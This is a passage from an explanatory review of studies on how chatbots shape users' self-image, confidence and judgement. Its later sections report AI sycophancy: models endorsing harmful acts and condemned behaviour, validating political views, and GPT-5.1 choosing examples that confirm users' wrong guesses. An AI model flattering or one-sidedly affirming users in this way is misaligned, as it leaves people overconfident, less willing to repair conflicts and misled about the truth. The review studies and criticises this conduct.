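If many people shift toward the same chatbot, they should become more like one another. To test this, Li and colleagues compared every pair among the 46 people who had discussed personal topics. The average distance between two people fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 1.3 points per trait.

The reported statistics make this result look much more certain than it is. Forty-six people form 1,035 pairs, and the test treated each pair as an independent observation. But every participant appears in 45 of the pairs, so a noticeable change in one person's ratings alters 45 observations. A better test would shuffle or resample people instead of pairs. Even then, the convergence could be partly the noise effect that Izuma and Kakinuma described, because the study had no group that only filled in the questionnaire twice.

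The worry about homogenization is still reasonable. People usually influence each other's self-image in small circles, and that influence differs from circle to circle, but millions of people talk to the same few models. Li and colleagues fear that this could reduce the variety of self-concepts that different cultures produce. They also give an example of harm to an individual, in which a socially indifferent person comes to believe that they are enthusiastic and then runs into conflict with people who know them to be indifferent.

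Both harms require the shift to last or build up. A change of two points that disappears within hours would not matter much. Participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the conversation, and Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term states. They cite studies of human conversation in which such changes carried over to later occasions, but whether this happens with chatbots is unknown.

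### What the researchers propose

Li and colleagues propose several safeguards, but their experiment did not test any of them. One is for a chatbot to disclose its personality, for instance by telling users that it tends to be optimistic and supportive and that this may affect how they see things. Disclosure is honest and easy to add, but there is some reason to doubt that it would reduce the shift, because people who judged the chatbot's traits more accurately tended to shift more. This is only a correlation, and noticing a personality is different from being told that it might influence you. Still, much more specific warnings about slanted autocomplete did not protect writers.

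Another proposal is to let users choose or adjust the personality. ChatGPT has offered a set of selectable personalities since the release of GPT-5. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Sixty people used it to talk through a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They could set all the sliders at the start and then change one per turn. Participants valued the control. They also saw the chatbot as more human and reported more trust in it, which may make it more influential. The study did not measure how participants saw themselves.

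It is also unclear how much variety adjustable personalities would produce. Preferences differed between the three tasks, but in all of them people cared that the chatbot was engaging, helpful and decent. If most users set their sliders that way, many will end up with a personality close to the default.

Character.AI lets users create characters and chat with them, and it had about 18 million characters by 2025. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 Reddit discussions about the platform. They describe users as both performers and directors, who shape a character's identity while trying out identities of their own. With so many characters, users are less likely to converge on a single personality. But a character that users design for themselves might affect them more deeply, and some users in the discussions described emotional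 attachment or embarrassment. Because these people chose to write about their experiences, their posts can't show how often this happens or whether it changes anyone's self-concept.

Li and colleagues also suggest that chatbots should occasionally ask users whether the conversation has given them a new perspective on themselves. Their survey ended with a similar question, and most people in the group that had shifted answered no. A user who sincerely answers no might therefore be falsely reassured. The question could still be useful if it makes people stop and think, but that needs to be tested separately.

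The stronger measures proposed for children and people with an unstable sense of self are training the model to express less personality, limiting session length and steering conversations away from personal topics. The experiment offers some support for the last measure, since it found no significant shift after impersonal topics. But people who turn to a chatbot after a bad week usually want to talk about themselves, and changing the subject would not help them much. All the participants were aged 21 to 60, so the study provides no direct evidence about children.

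Despite their warnings about the effect, Li and colleagues also suggest using it to improve products. Because larger shifts in self-image went with more enjoyment, they propose that designers could give chatbots traits that users will come to share. If the shift does cause the enjoyment, a company that tests several personalities and keeps the one people enjoy most could unintentionally select the one that changes their self-image most.

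### Warmth, personalisation and shared opinions

Experiments have found that a chatbot's warmth and its knowledge of the user influence people less than one might expect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. Its warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Its tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

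The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, was the most persuasive, judging by how participants' confidence changed. Warmth or tailoring alone made it less persuasive, but combining them restored the effect. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between versions. Removing a chatbot's emojis would therefore not make it harmless. The warmth tested was rather superficial, though, and people may respond differently to a chatbot they have confided in for weeks.

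Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, gave each of 360 people one of eight chatbots that asked them to donate to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbots' overall personality did not affect donation decisions, but it did affect how people felt. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot were in a worse mood and trusted the chatbot less, yet they tended to donate more. How much users like a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

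A chatbot's opinions may matter more to users than its personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to assistants with different personalities and opinions. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and rated them as warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and competent. A company that adapts its chatbot to what users like would therefore be under more pressure to match their opinions than their personalities. But a high rating for persuasiveness doesn't show that an assistant changed anyone's mind, and one that already agrees with a user has little to persuade them of, though it might make them more certain.

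These studies measured users' decisions or their impressions of the chatbot, and few experiments on warmth measure how users see themselves. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes close by measuring self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what they set out to do. It compared an empathetic exercise coach with a non-empathetic one over several weeks. Self-efficacy changed by about the same amount with both, though the empathetic coach seemed somewhat better at raising step counts.

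Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with one group, had profiles of a second group based on a long questionnaire, and had no information about a third. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Akbulut and colleagues also report that getting advice from AI can affect people's willingness to ask other people for it.

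All three groups used a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how people would have changed over five days without one. Akbulut and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot's access to past conversations had no effect on users' social or emotional health, but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

Akbulut and colleagues also found and fixed an unplanned influence before the main study by running a small pilot and reading the conversations carefully. In the two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. They changed its instructions for all groups and ran further internal pilots to check that the change had worked. The check concerned what the model wrote, so it did not establish whether the original version would have upset people.

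### Talking to a future self

Some products address self-image much more directly. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants aged 18 to 28 spoke for at least seven minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. Each participant first named a real decision they were facing, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. The system then aged their photograph, cloned their voice and used a language model to write memories of the life that followed from one of the options.

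Some participants met only a version of themselves who had chosen their first option, and others met only a version who had chosen their second. A third group met both. A fourth group met both and also a version who had taken a path the AI came up with, such as becoming a bioengineering professor when the participant was torn between medicine and engineering. A control group thought the decision over without AI.

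Meeting one future self seemed to draw people toward that self's choice. Of those who met the first option's future self, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. These effects are described as significant in the paper's abstract, but the paper's own p-values (0.068 and 0.054) miss the usual threshold. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the differences amount to about seven people against three for the first option and six against two for the second.

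Showing both options had a clearer effect. Of the people who met both future selves, 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. The switches went in both directions, so balance removed most of the push toward one particular option. It did not reduce the system's influence, however, because more people changed their choice than in any single-option group. These changes could reflect better thinking or confusion, and the study did not follow participants to find out what they did or whether they were glad of it. People who had changed their minds were less firm in their intentions afterwards. Each future self also described a life that had turned out well, so even the balanced version left out the possibility that law school might be a mistake.

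In the group with three future selves, 20% of people left a session of about ten minutes preferring a life path that a language model had picked for them. Only 2.7% of the control group chose anything outside their original two options. Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this as an expansion of human choice, and it may well be for someone who had never thought of teaching. But the control group received no third suggestion. The comparison shows that some people will take up a new idea when they are offered one, and presenting the same idea on paper might have worked as well.

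People in all four AI groups felt more connected to their future selves afterwards, but the control group, which only thought about the decision, had about the same increase, from 3.80 to 4.16. Changes in people's sense of agency and in how conflicted they felt also did not differ significantly between the groups.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw four design principles from this work. Systems should show several futures by default, make clear that they are simulations, let users correct a portrayal that feels wrong, and support users' own deliberation instead of giving advice. The experiment bears on the first principle because it compared different numbers of futures. The other three are proposals. Letting users correct the portrayal seems especially worth testing, because people may find it hard to dispute a claim about their character when they hear it in their own voice.

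### Changing self-image on purpose

Some changes in self-concept are welcome. People go to therapy or keep a diary partly to see themselves differently, and a chatbot might help them do that. Li and colleagues write that positive feedback from AI can improve self-concept, citing two exploratory experiments in which Hung and colleagues added chatbots to brief exercises in gratitude and self-affirmation (reflecting on one's values or strengths). They also cite evidence that criticism from AI tools that assess people's faces can make users see themselves more negatively.

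*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs after a breakup, and reports that a single session produced a lasting reduction in distress. After the session, 61.7% of users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group that only filled in surveys. Among those who responded a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. A feeling of insight doesn't guarantee that the new belief is true. Someone might feel much better after wrongly concluding that the breakup was entirely the other person's fault. But these users had come to the chatbot to change how they thought, unlike someone who wanted to chat about holidays and came away with a slightly different idea of their own character.

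Li and colleagues suggest chatbots that infer a user's personality from conversation and express positive traits consistent with it, to make the user's self-concept both more positive and more accurate. These two aims can conflict. If a user really is disorganised, making them feel better about it may mean giving them a less accurate view of themselves, and a chatbot designed to please will probably do that. Unless the user has agreed to it, this would also be a hidden attempt to change how they see themselves, even if the purpose is kind. Li and colleagues say the approach would first need long-term studies and ethical review.

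The most intimate kind of chatbot personality is a self-clone, which imitates the user's own way of talking. Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, interviewed 16 mental health professionals and 6 potential users about self-clones. Their case for self-clones builds on established methods, such as writing letters to oneself or the "empty chair" exercise in Gestalt therapy, in which a person talks to an imagined part of themselves. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which self-affirmations activated regions involved in thinking about the self more strongly when read in a clone of the person's own voice than in another voice. This makes it plausible that messages in a person's own voice have more effect, but brain activity can't show that they help people.

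The risks Shirvani and colleagues discuss include confusion about one's identity and the reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself. The second risk follows almost directly from the design. If someone constantly runs themselves down, an accurate clone will do the same, and they will hear their worst opinions of themselves repeated by what seems to be a second voice. Designers can make the clone a kinder or wiser variant of the user, but then it no longer simply speaks as the user would, and someone has to decide what the better version would say. The researchers recommend basing that decision on established forms of therapy, involving professionals where appropriate, and limiting such tools to people with mild difficulties. They based their framework on interviews and have not yet tested it on people using a self-clone.

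## How does an AI's stated confidence change users' confidence in themselves?

Some AI systems state how sure they are, usually as a percentage beside the answer. Designers add this figure to show users how far to trust the system, but it can also change how far users trust their own judgement. This self-confidence is narrower than a belief about one's character, such as being cheerful or stingy, but it affects whether users check an answer or ask someone else.

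Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether individuals in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They then moved a slider left for "less" or right for "more", moving it further to show greater confidence, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone.

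The AI was a conventional prediction model that showed only its answer and a confidence percentage. The middle block used questions chosen so that the model was right 80% of the time. Its average confidence on them was 80.4%, which closely matched its accuracy. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

In the middle block, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so any change in their confidence had to come from what they had seen on earlier questions. Li and colleagues measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's. This gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while people worked with the AI, and was still 0.30 smaller than at the start after the AI was removed. People's accuracy did not change, so they had not become better at the task.

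The AI's role had no detectable effect on the shift in participants' confidence. The AI advised one group. For a second group, the computer took whichever answer had the higher confidence, the person's or the AI's. A third group only watched the AI decide, and their confidence shifted too. The advised group also gave a final answer after seeing the AI's. Their average confidence was 8 points from the AI's for their first answers, but only 3 points from it for their final answers.

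The experiment had no control condition without the AI, so it can't show how people's confidence would have changed over 120 predictions on their own. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, and familiarity with the task might have made them more confident anyway. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. But unusually high first ratings tend to fall when people rate themselves again, so these declines don't establish that the AI caused the change.

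Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while they worked together and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, the gap shrank by 0.32 during the joint work and was 0.18 smaller afterwards, but the latter difference was not statistically significant. Feedback therefore weakened the shift but did not clearly eliminate it. The researchers' explanation is that feedback reminds people how often they are wrong, which gives them something other than the AI to base their confidence on.

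### Expected calibration error

Whether such a shift does harm depends on whether it brings confidence closer to accuracy. Li and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts a person's answers into bins by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps. Bins with more answers count for more:

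ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here N is the total number of answers, n₁ is the number in the first bin, a₁ is the share of answers in that bin that were right, and c₁ is the average confidence across that bin. Li and colleagues used four bins.

Grouping answers into bins by confidence keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling out. Suppose someone gives 20 answers at 60% confidence and gets 14 right (70%), then gives 20 at 90% confidence and gets 16 right (80%). Their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so they seem perfectly calibrated overall. But they were 10 points underconfident in the first bin and 10 points overconfident in the second, so their expected calibration error is 10 points.

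If a person states the same confidence every time, there is only one bin, and the error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows two such invented users, each right 64% of the time, as their confidence shifts toward an AI's stated confidence of 80%.

| | Overconfident user | Gap | Underconfident user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before working with the AI | 72% | 8 points | 58% | 6 points |
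| After a small shift | 76% | 12 points | 62% | 2 points |
| After a larger shift | 78% | 14 points | 72% | 8 points |

The overconfident user's calibration worsens from the first step. The underconfident user's calibration improves until their confidence reaches 64%. Past that point they become overconfident, and above 70% they are worse calibrated than when they started.

Most participants resembled the first user. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so any movement toward the AI's confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Participants were right 64% of the time and the AI was 80% confident, which left a wide range where this could happen. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so lowering their confidence toward the AI's brought it closer to their accuracy. The remaining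 44 were underconfident. None of them was more confident than the AI, because that would have required being right more than 80% of the time.

The AI caused this harm without exaggerating. An honest system that is better than its users at a task can make them overconfident in themselves by stating how sure it is, and a more accurate system could increase their overconfidence further.

Li and colleagues also report that badly calibrated people tended to reach less accurate final decisions. The correlation was weak when the AI gave advice (r = −0.22) and stronger when the more confident party's answer won automatically (r = −0.43). That makes sense, because choosing the more confident party's answer works badly when the human's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Before people worked with the AI, the more accurate ones were slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this relationship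 disappeared once they started working with it.

### A more cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison, because its participants all used the same AI but saw different versions of its confidence. Three hundred novices judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 pictures. For each of the next 100, they gave their own judgement and then saw the AI's. Finally, they took a test with neither the correct answers nor the AI.

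The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, most of which were close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration on the test, lowering their expected calibration error by 4.6 percentage points. The people who used it improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart, and showed no sign of having learned which cells to be less sure about. They had picked up the AI's general level of confidence, much as Li and colleagues' participants seem to have done. The confident version did not worsen people's calibration, perhaps because nearly half of their answers were already at the extremes before they used the AI.

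Participants in this experiment were still badly overconfident after seeing the right answer 100 times in a row. Feedback may be better at weakening an AI's influence than at correcting the overconfidence people already have.

Designers could take these findings as a reason to understate an AI's confidence, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects doing so covertly. It argues that the accurate figure should stay available and that any softened version should be labelled. No one has tested whether a softened figure still works once users know about it. Understating confidence might also make users' immediate decisions worse. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI that overstated its confidence, presumably because they followed good advice more often. A tutor and a diagnostic tool might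 therefore need different confidence displays, even if the same model runs both.

### Do people overrate themselves after using AI?

The headline of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* makes a broader claim than the experiments it refers to, which Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. In the first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They had to consult it at least once per problem. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

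For the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added a no-AI control and promised a small payment for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems right | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so this comparison does not support the headline. Using ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. They seem to have judged the benefit about right and been as overconfident as they would have been without it.

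The first experiment also measured self-image directly. Before starting, participants estimated how many problems they would solve without AI, and afterwards they estimated how many they would have solved without it. Both estimates averaged 11.6. Participants had also expected beforehand to solve 16.0 with AI, so most of their overestimate came from their expectations.

Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated their scores by far the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Using AI reduced this difference between weak and strong performers. People who said they understood AI well overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (r of about 0.2 in both experiments), which gives little support to the idea that teaching people about AI will help them judge themselves more accurately.

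Misjudging a score earned jointly with an AI matters most when the user later has to work alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, then did worse in an exam without it and did not recognise the decline. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three modes designed to make people think, using two learning tasks and 85 participants. People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Guided hints produced the most learning. Another mode, future-self explanations, brought people's sense of how much they understood closest to how much they actually understood, but it was more work. A company that asks its users only whether they understood the answer would probably miss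 this gap.

Users' confidence in themselves can also fall. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people writing with a language model and found that their self-efficacy tended to fall over time, while their trust in the model grew. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people doing a diagnostic task became overconfident when AI supported their judgement, and underconfident when it supported both their memory and judgement. People without support were the best calibrated. This is a guess, but people who still do part of the work may take credit for the rest, while those who do very little may begin to doubt that they could manage alone.

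### What "I'm not sure" does

Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a percentage, but their wording conveys it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 100% for "I know it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, though the large ones are hard to dismiss.

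The effect may also depend on whose doubt the phrase expresses. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

Their own experiment comes closest to showing how displaying a language model's uncertainty affects people's confidence in themselves. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

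Without uncertainty information, people rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. The single score lowered this to 4.09 and the diagram to 3.96. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ detectably between the groups, so the displays affected how people rated themselves more than how they rated the system. None of the displays improved accuracy. People were right only about two-thirds of the time, so lower confidence was probably an improvement, although a five-point rating can't be converted directly into a percentage.

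Showing uncertainty in finer detail did not make people more careful. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unmarked words seemed reliable. People who saw the diagram clicked fewer links and searched the web less. But the displays also looked quite different, so the level of detail may not be the only reason for these results.

An AI's explanations, and their length, also affect users' confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. They generally estimated too high, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions rose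 from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw the AI's explanation, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%. *Knowing (not) to know*, however, reports that experts judged their own performance more accurately after learning how an AI made its predictions. Learning how a system works may have a different effect from reading its explanation of one answer.

Steyvers and colleagues found a partial remedy in matching the wording of an explanation to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that the explanation sounded doubtful when that probability was low. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models do not reliably match their wording to this probability on their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which models reported an average confidence of 94%,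 regardless of how good their explanations were. Current models may do better, and developers can check this before release using questions with known answers.

### From income predictions to conversation

Li and colleagues warn against assuming that their result holds for language models. Their participants saw 40 percentages in a row and answered on the same scale, which makes imitation easy. Someone chatting about a tax form doesn't see a series of percentages and never states their own confidence as a number. Numbers may not be necessary, though, because Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pairs of people solved a task by talking, and the confidence they expressed in words converged too.

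None of these experiments tested this question directly. A direct test would give people chatbots that differ only in how sure they sound, then measure how sure people are of their own answers to new questions without the chatbot. Villavicencio and colleagues used fixed answers instead of a conversation, and measured confidence only while the AI's answer was available.

Many conversations also concern questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to quit a job. If a person is 80% sure they should quit, researchers can't calculate how well calibrated that confidence is, and the person won't get immediate feedback. A chatbot that sounds confident or simply agrees with them might still make them surer, but researchers would have to measure that effect by comparing the change in certainty with a control group's.

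### When to show confidence, and with what feedback

Asking users to answer first does not seem to protect their self-confidence, since Li and colleagues' participants did so on every question and their self-confidence still shifted. Leaving out the AI's confidence percentage might protect it, since people who saw only "blast" or "non-blast" ended up no worse calibrated than they began. But users then lose information that helps them decide when to trust the system. One compromise would be to show confidence only when it is unusually low, but these experiments did not test that.

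The evidence favours chatbots that explain their answers briefly and express doubt plainly in the first person, as long as the doubt matches how reliable the model actually is. If a chatbot said "I'm not sure" before every answer, users couldn't tell which answers were less reliable.

Correctness feedback is practical where answers can be checked quickly, as in maths exercises or code with tests. Li and colleagues also suggest two measures they did not test. Products could show people how well humans usually do on similar tasks, or match the AI's expressed confidence to the user, with a less confident AI for overconfident people. To match confidence, a developer would need to know how often each user is right without help, which would require having them answer a fair number of questions alone.

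## What does an agreeable AI do to users' judgement?

A chatbot can also make people surer of themselves by agreeing with them, even if it expresses no confidence. Agreement is easy to check when a user gets a fact wrong, but facts alone can't settle most personal questions. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts them but still flatters them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, which means affirming users themselves, including their actions, point of view and self-image.

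They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three sets of messages and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. Another 6,560 messages described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The remaining 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had condemned the poster, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human reply explained that visitors are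 meant to take their rubbish home.

These rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly did not, which for the median model was 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the condemned posts, Gemini sided with the author 18% of the time and Qwen 79%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. A gap that wide suggests developers have a good deal of control over how agreeable their models are.

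### Who was in the right?

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others talked to one that disapproved.

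People who got the endorsing replies felt more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of people who got disapproving replies.

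A warm, chatty reply had the same effect on these judgements as a machine-like one, and it made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. The content of the replies may matter more, since the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Participants still rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Many called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as objective were swayed more.

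It is hard to say how much of this is due to agreement, because every participant received either approval or disapproval. Approval may have made people surer, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Also, the forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants in the real disputes may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot made them more willing to apologise when they had no reason to.

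### Politics and self-image

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in politics, using three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In it, 1,083 people had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's view on gun control and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

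The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. After talking to the validating chatbots about politics, people were also more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

An agreeable chatbot usually both validates users and gives them facts that support their side. The third experiment separated the two by having some chatbots supply such facts and others only validate. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

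*The AI's Poker Face* found much the same division in spoken conversations about feminism between GPT-4o and people in the UK. Among people whose chatbot had no assigned stance, 98% of conversations contained sycophancy. Sycophancy was associated with feeling that the model agreed and with enjoying the conversation, but not with any change of opinion. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's would be, because the researchers observed sycophancy rather than varying it, and only around one in ten conversations in the whole study had none. But the chatbot with no assigned stance also moved people, on average, toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough, whereas a model that merely echoed its users would have pushed them in both directions.

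### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

An agreeable AI can mislead people without flattering them or saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the new example fits both the guess and the real rule, so the player can't use it to tell which is right.

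Batista and Griffiths ask what would happen to an ideal reasoner, who changes their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The calculation is easiest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under the guess ÷ chance of the example under the real rule)

Suppose a player thinks the narrow rule is 60% likely and the real one 40%, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that every example goes up by two under the narrow rule, but only one in ten does under the real rule. Seeing 8-10-12 then multiplies the odds by ten, to 15 to 1, so the player is now 94% sure of the wrong rule. A second such example raises that to over 99%.

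The player's arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot chose its examples to match the guess, and would have done so whether or not the guess was right. The player assumed that it drew them from the real rule. If it had, nine out of ten examples would have broken the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such reasoners gets no closer to the truth on average. Here, 60% of players propose the narrow rule and become 93.75% sure of it after one example. The other 40% propose the real rule and receive an example drawn from it. For a tenth of them, the example happens to go up by two, so they also become 93.75% sure of the narrow rule. The rest see an example that rules it out. Individual players are now much more certain, but their average confidence in the narrow rule is still 60%, because 64% of them are at 93.75% and 36% are at zero.

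Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. In each round, players gave their guess and said how confident they were.

| Examples the AI gave | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

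By default, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. Players who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they became unsure of their wrong answers. This drop in confidence is somewhat uncertain, because 16% of the group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

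A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which examples to give, and 11.8% found the rule. So praise did no obvious extra harm, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

The result for GPT-5.1 may reflect a language model's tendency to continue patterns rather than anything like a wish to please, since 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6. Batista and Griffiths list this among several possible causes, along with training on users' approval. The player is equally misled either way, but training a model to flatter less would not help much if the cause is pattern continuation.

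### Thirty decisions with a no-AI control

None of these experiments shows that people decide worse with an ordinary chatbot than they would have done alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and few of their colleagues expected the result. They gave 1,500 US adults ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that other researchers had compiled. People had to divide money between savings and shares, estimate a tax bill, decide how much of a prize to take from a winner and give to the loser, or say what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Most decisions affected how much money they or someone else received.

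In one task, participants each had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent had a 10% risk of being lost and would otherwise double. Participants first said whether they were leaning toward sending little or nothing or toward sending a substantial amount. Then they either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

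The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. If users had taken its responses at face value, those who leaned toward generosity should have become more generous, and those who leaned against it less generous.

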